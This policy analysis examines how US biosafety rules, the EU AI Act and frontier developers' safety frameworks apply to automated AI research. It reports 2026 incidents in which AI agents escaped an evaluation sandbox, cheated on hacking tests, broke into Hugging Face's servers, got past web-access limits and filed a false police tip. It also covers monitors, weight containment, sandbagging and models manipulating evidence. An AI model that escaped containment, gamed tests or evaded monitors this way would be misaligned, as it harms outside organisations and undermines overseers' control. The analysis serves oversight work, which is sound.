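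The U.S. government's new policy of 20 July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal could fall under this ban, and an official at the institution must certify the application. If the proposal might fall under the ban, a local committee assesses its risks and benefits and drafts a plan to keep the work from becoming prohibited research. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes prohibited research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

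Even people who favour tighter control had mixed reactions. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says that agencies could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM official says that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease.

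In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the agency's flagged projects on hold until NIH set its own requirements. Agencies' guidance was due by 17 November. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no guidance from NIH.

### Who decides what is dangerous?

A rule about an experiment's likely result depends on a forecast, and experts disagree about forecasts. Under the 2026 policy, researchers should consider outcomes that specialists would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", but not those that are technically possible and highly unlikely. Two virologists who put the chance of a more contagious virus at 2% and 20% could therefore classify the same experiment differently.

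People may also disagree about which virus to compare a modified one with. In 2022 scientists at Boston University gave the original Covid virus the spike protein of the milder Omicron variant. In one test, the hybrid killed 80% of the mice, while the original virus killed all of them and Omicron killed none. The hybrid was therefore less deadly than the original virus but much deadlier than Omicron. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. The university replied that it did not need permission because NIH had not directly paid for the experiment.

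The scientist who wants to do an experiment is usually the first to classify it. The 2026 policy adds checks on that judgment. Funding agencies must review researchers' statements for every proposal they consider, and the federal review body may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. A wrong "no" that gets past the agency therefore has at least a 75% chance of not being audited that year. But the penalties are serious. A researcher or institution can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant terms must also treat compliance as material to payment, which makes it easier to sue over a false statement under the False Claims Act. That law lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a worried colleague might expose a breach that an auditor would miss.

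Funding conditions have much less effect on a laboratory that does not want the funding. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties. The main exception covers only a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. Under the 2026 policy, institutions with federal life-science funding must report their privately funded work of this kind each year, but institutions without that funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take legislation. A company that never applies for a grant could therefore do many of these experiments legally.

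NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending ordinary safety rules to all laboratory biomedical research on biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the experiment. The new policy would replace guidelines that began in 1976 and now cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the draft would add natural pathogens and toxins. The draft also includes monitoring, since institutions would have to report any incident in the two highest-containment types of laboratory, including potential exposures.

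### When the work moves abroad

Strict rules have sent experiments abroad before. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required a P4 laboratory under the American guidelines. The group took the work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, where contamination with rat DNA ruined it. Scientists working with Genentech, a young biotechnology company, instead built the gene from chemicals. The strictest rules did not apply to synthetic DNA, and these scientists succeeded first.

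American funding rules can also apply to research abroad, at least formally. During the 2014 pause, NIH considered a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to alter bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes emails that suggest NIH's reviewers discussed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let the work proceed. NIH required EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

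One altered virus later made mice sicker than the original did. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, but EcoHealth said it had. EcoHealth also submitted a required progress report almost two years late, and the Wuhan institute never gave NIH the laboratory notebooks it asked for. (The bat viruses in these experiments were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19.) HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years in 2023 and EcoHealth for five years in January 2025. These severe penalties came years after the experiments. Once the United States stops funding a foreign laboratory, it loses its main way to get that laboratory's records.

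### No grant to withhold

Frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so a government could not control it by threatening their grants. It would need a statute, or control over something developers cannot easily replace, such as advanced chips. A statute would still have to define the forbidden research. Proposed moratoriums on AI projects that could lead to self-improvement would face the "non-trivial likelihood" problem, and the company's own researchers would be the first to estimate that likelihood.

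Containment may be easier to apply to AI. A developer could encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that they run only on chips holding a secret key. A copy that escaped without the key could not run, much as Curtiss's bacteria were designed to die without the chemical they needed. But bacteria survive by chance mutations, and Curtiss could count the survivors. A capable model might look for the key or persuade someone to supply it, and no laboratory test gives a reliable figure, such as one in 100 million, for the chance that it would succeed.

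The biology rules also rely on a natural boundary between designing something and making it that AI research lacks. The 2026 policy generally leaves purely computational work alone, even the design of a dangerous virus, and applies when a researcher proposes to make the virus. An AI system that writes a better training method can start using it on the same computers within minutes. A regulator would have to create a barrier between writing the method and using it, for instance by requiring a separate, isolated cluster for experiments in which models change their successors. The regulator could then relax the rules for particular experiments once contained tests had shown them to be harmless, as NIH did with E. coli.

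## The EU AI Act and models used only inside the company

A government with no grants to withhold has to control AI research by law, and the law has to specify what event makes it apply to a company. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is modeled on product safety law, in which most duties begin when a company sells or supplies a product. This approach suits a chatbot but is much harder to apply to a model that the developer never sells and uses only to build the next one. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a model at all.

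Even models that do go on sale can stay in-house for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate from May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

### Selling a model or using it in-house

The two most important legal terms are "placing on the market", which means first making something available on the EU market, and "putting into service", which means supplying it for first use in the EU, either to a customer or for the company's "own use". The Act also distinguishes a model, which is the trained network itself, from a system, which combines a model with the interface and tools that let it do things.

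Article 2 applies the Act to AI systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. On a quick reading, a developer that runs its own model in-house has put a system into service without placing a model on the market. This matters because almost all of the Act's duties on frontier developers concern the model. The stricter rules for systems cover a list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that does not include AI research.

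### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because the model has so many users or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on the model. A company might argue that an in-house model has no value chain, but this argument is weak if the model helps to build products that have customers.

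The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may have to do so before training ends, because companies reserve computing power in advance.

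A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This power could become important if automated research keeps reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
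- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The word "development" takes the second duty back to a time before release, but only for a model that the Act covers.

### The case for covering internal use

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out several ways to bring internal models within the Act. He finds the route through Recital 97 most persuasive. (Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law that help judges interpret its articles but cannot override them.) Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. A model that does AI research needs access to code, chips and tools, so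 in practice it is nearly always part of a system. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also think this route would cover most general-purpose models in operational use in-house.

The same recital has a narrow exception for purely internal processes. The process must not be essential to providing a product or service to anyone else and must not affect people's rights. Writing the training code for a commercial model looks essential to providing that model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds a third condition, also based on Recital 97, that the model must not have systemic risk. A frontier model would fail that condition however its developer used it.

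Another of Pistillo's arguments relies on a broad reading of "placing on the market" that includes use in the developer's own business. The Act's definition does cover free supply for use in a commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines list use in internal processes among their examples. But this reading would give the two legal terms almost the same meaning, and Pistillo doubts that it fits the natural meaning of the words. A third argument is that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models, it would exempt the most capable ones but could still apply to a weak, specialised system that a company used in-house.

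The argument from Recital 97 is the strongest of the three. However, Pistillo rejects a generous reading of another recital, on research, by citing court rulings that a recital cannot depart from the articles. A developer's lawyers could cite the same rulings against him, because Article 2 leaves "putting into service" out of its rule for models. His best reply is that Recital 97 only explains when a company has placed a model on the market, so it doesn't contradict the articles. This seems right, but Pistillo calls the whole question open.

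### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that also helps the company's lawyers and recruiters plainly doesn't qualify. A model trained only to do AI research would be a harder case, and the answer would depend on what "scientific" means.

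Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a full-scale factory. By analogy, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception is scientific research. Using an AI agent to find more efficient ways to use the company's chips is product research, so the exemption would not cover it.

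The analogy is helpful but not decisive. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and the EU's data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A developer would presumably prefer that interpretation. But automated research at a frontier developer is mostly meant to produce a better commercial model, and it would be strange to call that purely scientific.

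Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. If in-house use counts as putting a system into service, the exclusion ends on the day the company starts using the system for real work, even if it has not released the system. Article 2(8) therefore can't settle whether in-house use counts, because the scope of the exclusion depends on that question. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the drafters probably had planned trials in mind rather than a model that breaks out of a test.

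The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This is probably the best argument for developers, because the exception has the authority of an article and "development" is a natural word for building a successor. The counterargument is again Recital 97, under which the company has already placed the model on the market by using it inside a system.

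The case that the AI Act covers a frontier model that staff in the EU use for everyday research is stronger than the case against. The case for coverage is much weaker if nobody in the EU uses the model, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" requires use "in the Union".

### What the Code of Practice adds before release

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns Article 55 into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the article. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

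A signatory must write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. It must then assess the model throughout its life, with lighter tests at set points during development, for example when training compute grows or the model gets new tools. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This condition is a design-stage control, since it could stop a model halfway through training. But the company chooses its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable.

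The Code treats loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible causes. It also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. When a company reports on a model, it must describe any use of that model in developing others. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

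Kwon and Casper found two gaps in these commitments. First, the detailed Model Report, covering the model's test results and capabilities, is due only when the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly see the general framework. Second, the company decides when a change is "material" enough to require a new assessment. It could let a model read its code in March, edit the code in April and launch training runs in May, and call each step minor, even though together they turn an assistant into something close to an independent researcher.

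Incident reports are due throughout a model's life, including before release. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

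The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines are short, but they depend on the company noticing the incident.

### Systems that keep learning

The Act's most direct rule on software that changes after sale covers high-risk systems. A provider must check such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A company selling software that ranks job applicants could therefore let it retrain on each month's applications without a new assessment, if it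 had planned and documented the retraining this way. If the software also began to judge video interviews, which the documentation did not mention, the company would probably need a new assessment.

The rule resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that the FDA approves each plan. For most uses on the EU's high-risk list, the provider does the assessment itself, so the same company writes and approves the list of permitted changes. The rule also does not cover automated AI research, which is not a high-risk use.

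### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the Act against their developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also interview staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A company that doesn't answer a request, or answers it inaccurately, may also face enforcement for that, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

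KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman warning that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". These are the strongest powers in the Act, but they work by keeping a model off the European market, so they would have little effect on a model that was never on it.

On 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered security, independent testing and monitoring after sale.

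In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen spoke publicly about such requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations. It adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's description closely matches the August questions, so these may be the same requests. No fine, restriction or recall had become public by early December.

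The Commission maintains that the Act already covers incidents that occur before a model is released. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less sure. He says experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public code library. The Commission evidently believes, then, that the Act covers at least some pre-release incidents, but in May it could not yet fine anyone for failing to report them.

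The EU also has trouble finding out about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of another break-in from a company's blog, Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best source on models that no outsider has seen. The office is also short of staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), though Fortune reported that the office was adding 38.

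The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, strengthened the AI Office in some respects. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the Office sole charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, even when another company in the group uses the system. They also refer to on-site inspections, periodic penalties and binding commitments. One authority could therefore supervise both a frontier model and the in-house agent built on it. But these recitals do not clearly extend the Act to internal use. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, including the one on systems that keep learning, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

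### A model that never leaves Texas

Suppose a company in Texas trains model A with 5 × 10^25 operations and never sells it. Model A writes the training code for model B, which the company sells in Europe. No employee in Europe uses model A.

| Time | What happens | What the Act probably requires |
|---|---|---|
| January | The company finishes training A | Nothing |
| February to April | A writes and tests B's training code | Nothing for A, and B's life as a model has not begun |
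| May to August | The company trains B | Notification that B will cross the threshold, and assessment of B's risks |
| September | The company starts selling B in Europe | A Model Report on B, with the AI Office's full powers over B |

If engineers in a Dublin office had used A, the company would have put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and it would probably have all the Article 55 duties for A. Without those engineers, the best remaining argument is that the Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. But A's output is training code that runs in Texas, and the product Europeans use is B. A regulator could argue that Europeans use A's output through B, but a court might hesitate to extend EU law to every AI tool that helped to make an imported product. Even if the argument succeeded, the Act would cover A as a system, and the duties that matter apply to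 models.

The Act would therefore regulate A mainly through its requirements for B. Article 55 requires the company to assess risks that stem from B's development, and a careful assessor would check whether A could have put a hidden flaw in B's code. The company must also explain in its report on B how it developed the model. But nobody would have to test whether A might escape or attack other networks while it worked. If A broke into a hospital's computers in Ohio in March, the company would probably not have to report it to the EU.

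A company can therefore easily avoid the Article 55 duties for its most capable model by keeping its European staff away from it, and still sell that model's successors in Europe. The gap will grow if companies decide to keep their strongest models internal, as some are now debating. The EU could close much of it by requiring anyone who sells a frontier model in Europe to apply those duties to every model that did substantial work on developing it. The AI Office could enforce this by restricting sales of B, which the company cares about, but the Office would still need records from Texas to find out what A had done.

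## Company thresholds for automated research, and the incidents of 2026

EU law may not fully cover models that a company uses only in-house, so the main limits on automated research are still those developers set for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises to add safeguards or stop. Each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides what to do about the results.

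### What three companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI self-improvement alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of the danger as "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

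| Threshold | Level of ability | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | To "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
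| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models that could "fully substitute" for all its research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubled rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation | Work on security, logging and alignment tests, with published risk reports, and a delay only in some competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, research levels (2025 version) | AI progress well above its historical rate because of AI, or a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at a similar cost | A safety review before large-scale internal use |

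OpenAI's duty to halt is the plainest of these promises, but the company can end the halt by writing the missing safeguards standard itself. The halt may also come late. One test for it is a fivefold speed-up that lasts "several months", and OpenAI's example of that speed is a new model generation every four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would complete about three generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it met this test. The other test, a superhuman research scientist, should apply sooner, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, says that OpenAI gives no criterion for it. The critique adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

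Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. If it reaches the automated research threshold, it will delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will do the same if its safeguards fall short of those of competitors at that level and it has strong evidence that every one of them can make a good case for safety. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause.

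A company that pauses alone could leave the field to less careful ones. But every developer can make the same argument, and with several of them close together at the frontier, Anthropic will rarely be sure that it is well ahead. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the commitment that remains unconditional at this threshold is to pursue the goals in a public safety roadmap. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". One of them, which could still matter a lot for self-improving AI, is to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

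Some changes strengthened the promises. In April 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category, where it had previously been part of "model autonomy". That September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Google DeepMind revised its framework the same month. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls it an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

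### The first test of the promise to halt

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category, and it received the rating for cybersecurity. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. For a Critical rating in cybersecurity, as in self-improvement, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

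OpenAI took narrower measures. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also suspended many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure environments. By 18 August, some Astra training met the new security requirements, which OpenAI was still putting in place. The company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

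OpenAI did pause, and says this delayed frontier research at great cost. But in practice "halt further development" meant a partial stop while the company decided what standard it had to meet, and no outsider had the authority to judge whether that kept the promise. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in principle, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That would be a design-stage control if a regulator adopted it.

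### How a company decides that it has crossed a line

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs the scores along with other evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

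Benchmark scores can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A score is too low if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. A score is too high if the model cheats. In July, most of the agents at the centre of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident already had correct answers to their hacking tests because they had cheated. Those answers were not evidence of whether the agents could solve the problems as set. But the agents were meanwhile breaking into a real company, a much more alarming ability that the test did not score.

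Staff surveys depend on people imagining how they would work without AI. This is harder under OpenAI's High threshold, which uses each researcher's 2024 productivity as the baseline, because anyone who joined later has no baseline to remember.

Companies also use their own models to rate the work. Anthropic used this method to estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. Small errors can distort such a figure. If AI led 10% of tasks, and the rating model identified all of them but also mislabeled 15% of the tasks that people led, the reported share would be 23.5%, more than double the true share. A model with bad intentions might also understate its role. In its recommendations for this threshold, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then have manipulated much of the key evidence.

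The overall rate of progress is harder to fake but difficult to interpret. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale (more computing power combined with better methods), a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase. METR's October estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is almost exactly at this threshold, but its margin of error extends well to either side. Anthropic also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

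In July Anthropic clarified that its threshold does not apply if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, if running out of easy discoveries would halve the pace but AI doubles it again, the company has not crossed the threshold. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of an explosion, since a steady trend may well continue. But people could have handed most of the research to AI even though the pace stayed steady, and they would need to supervise it as closely as if progress had sped up.

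### The minimum safeguards of 2025

The paper by Clymer and colleagues came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. A developer reaches its Threshold One when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the developer's software engineers and researchers. This test avoids measuring the pace of progress. If AI doubles a laboratory's output, losing it would halve that output, roughly the same as losing half the staff, so any larger gain puts the laboratory over the threshold. The fourfold gain that Anthropic researchers estimated in March would put the company well past it. Even if they exaggerated considerably, Anthropic has probably crossed it.

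Clymer and colleagues recommend that, by that point, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, and should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Developers should also have tools by then to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

AI agents reach Threshold Two when they can attain catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year) with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only in-house. Their security should be able to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing the models and the models from copying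 themselves to outside systems.

The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so developers don't have to act when they reach one. It also estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If preparation began in April 2025, these practices would be ready in the spring of 2027 at the earliest, which is probably too late for Threshold One.

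### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 the second safeguard, detecting agents that misuse compute, failed at OpenAI. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come from that account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

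| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such access, and messages between agents, in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. Evaluations resumed |
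| 11 July | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in publicly |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its models to the break-in, notified Hugging Face and told the public |

OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI contacted it.

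The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets there. The incident also affected a customer of the cloud company Modal and a few accounts on other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

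Training helped cause the problem. In one earlier run, models increasingly probed their environment for ways to cheat and sometimes received rewards for it. The models then had a reason to persist in the hacking test, because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after finding the right answer, because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

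OpenAI had better monitoring available but had used it mainly on internal deployment and its main training runs. For this test, it had deliberately switched off its deployment safeguards to see what the models could do. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A monitor will usually do well on an incident its developers have already studied, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle the next one. The human failure was more troubling, because people saw warning signs in May and June but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what those signs meant.

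In a late July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model and cut off researchers' access to it. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and arranged an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. This monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitors.

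The monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. The second rule is the more important improvement because staff would need a reason to let work continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

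The incident may also fall into the gap in EU law for models that stay in-house. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of the breach.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's disclosure in October involved less damage but raised a different problem for monitoring. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude during tests and in-house work: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data and getting past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had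 reported in July and September.

*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The department was Philadelphia's, and the website marked the tip as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

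Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It also restricted some kinds of internet access for its models during testing, which limits what they can reach rather than only adding monitoring. It had already introduced a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment after the summer's cybersecurity incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

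Blocking matters because many harmful actions take only a moment. An alert after 30 minutes might have limited the damage at Hugging Face, where the break-in lasted days, but it would have come too late to stop a false tip to the police. But a monitor can block an action only if it detects the harm in advance, and an AI agent filling in a form looks much the same whether or not the form is harmless.

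### What the FTC can punish

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began investigating the developers in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs models.

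The FTC is relying on its existing power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

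Deception law could make the voluntary frameworks partly enforceable. If a company told customers that it would halt development at a threshold and then carried on, the FTC could argue that it had misled them. But this would punish companies for breaking promises rather than for taking risks, so their lawyers might reasonably advise them to promise less. Anthropic's description of its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" would presumably help it in such a case. An unfairness claim doesn't require a broken promise, but it does require injury to consumers, which is difficult to show when a research model that nobody can buy breaks into another company's servers.

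State officials are also investigating. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details about the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. These inquiries may uncover records the companies would not have published, but the inquiries began only after the models had escaped.

### Keeping the strongest models in-house

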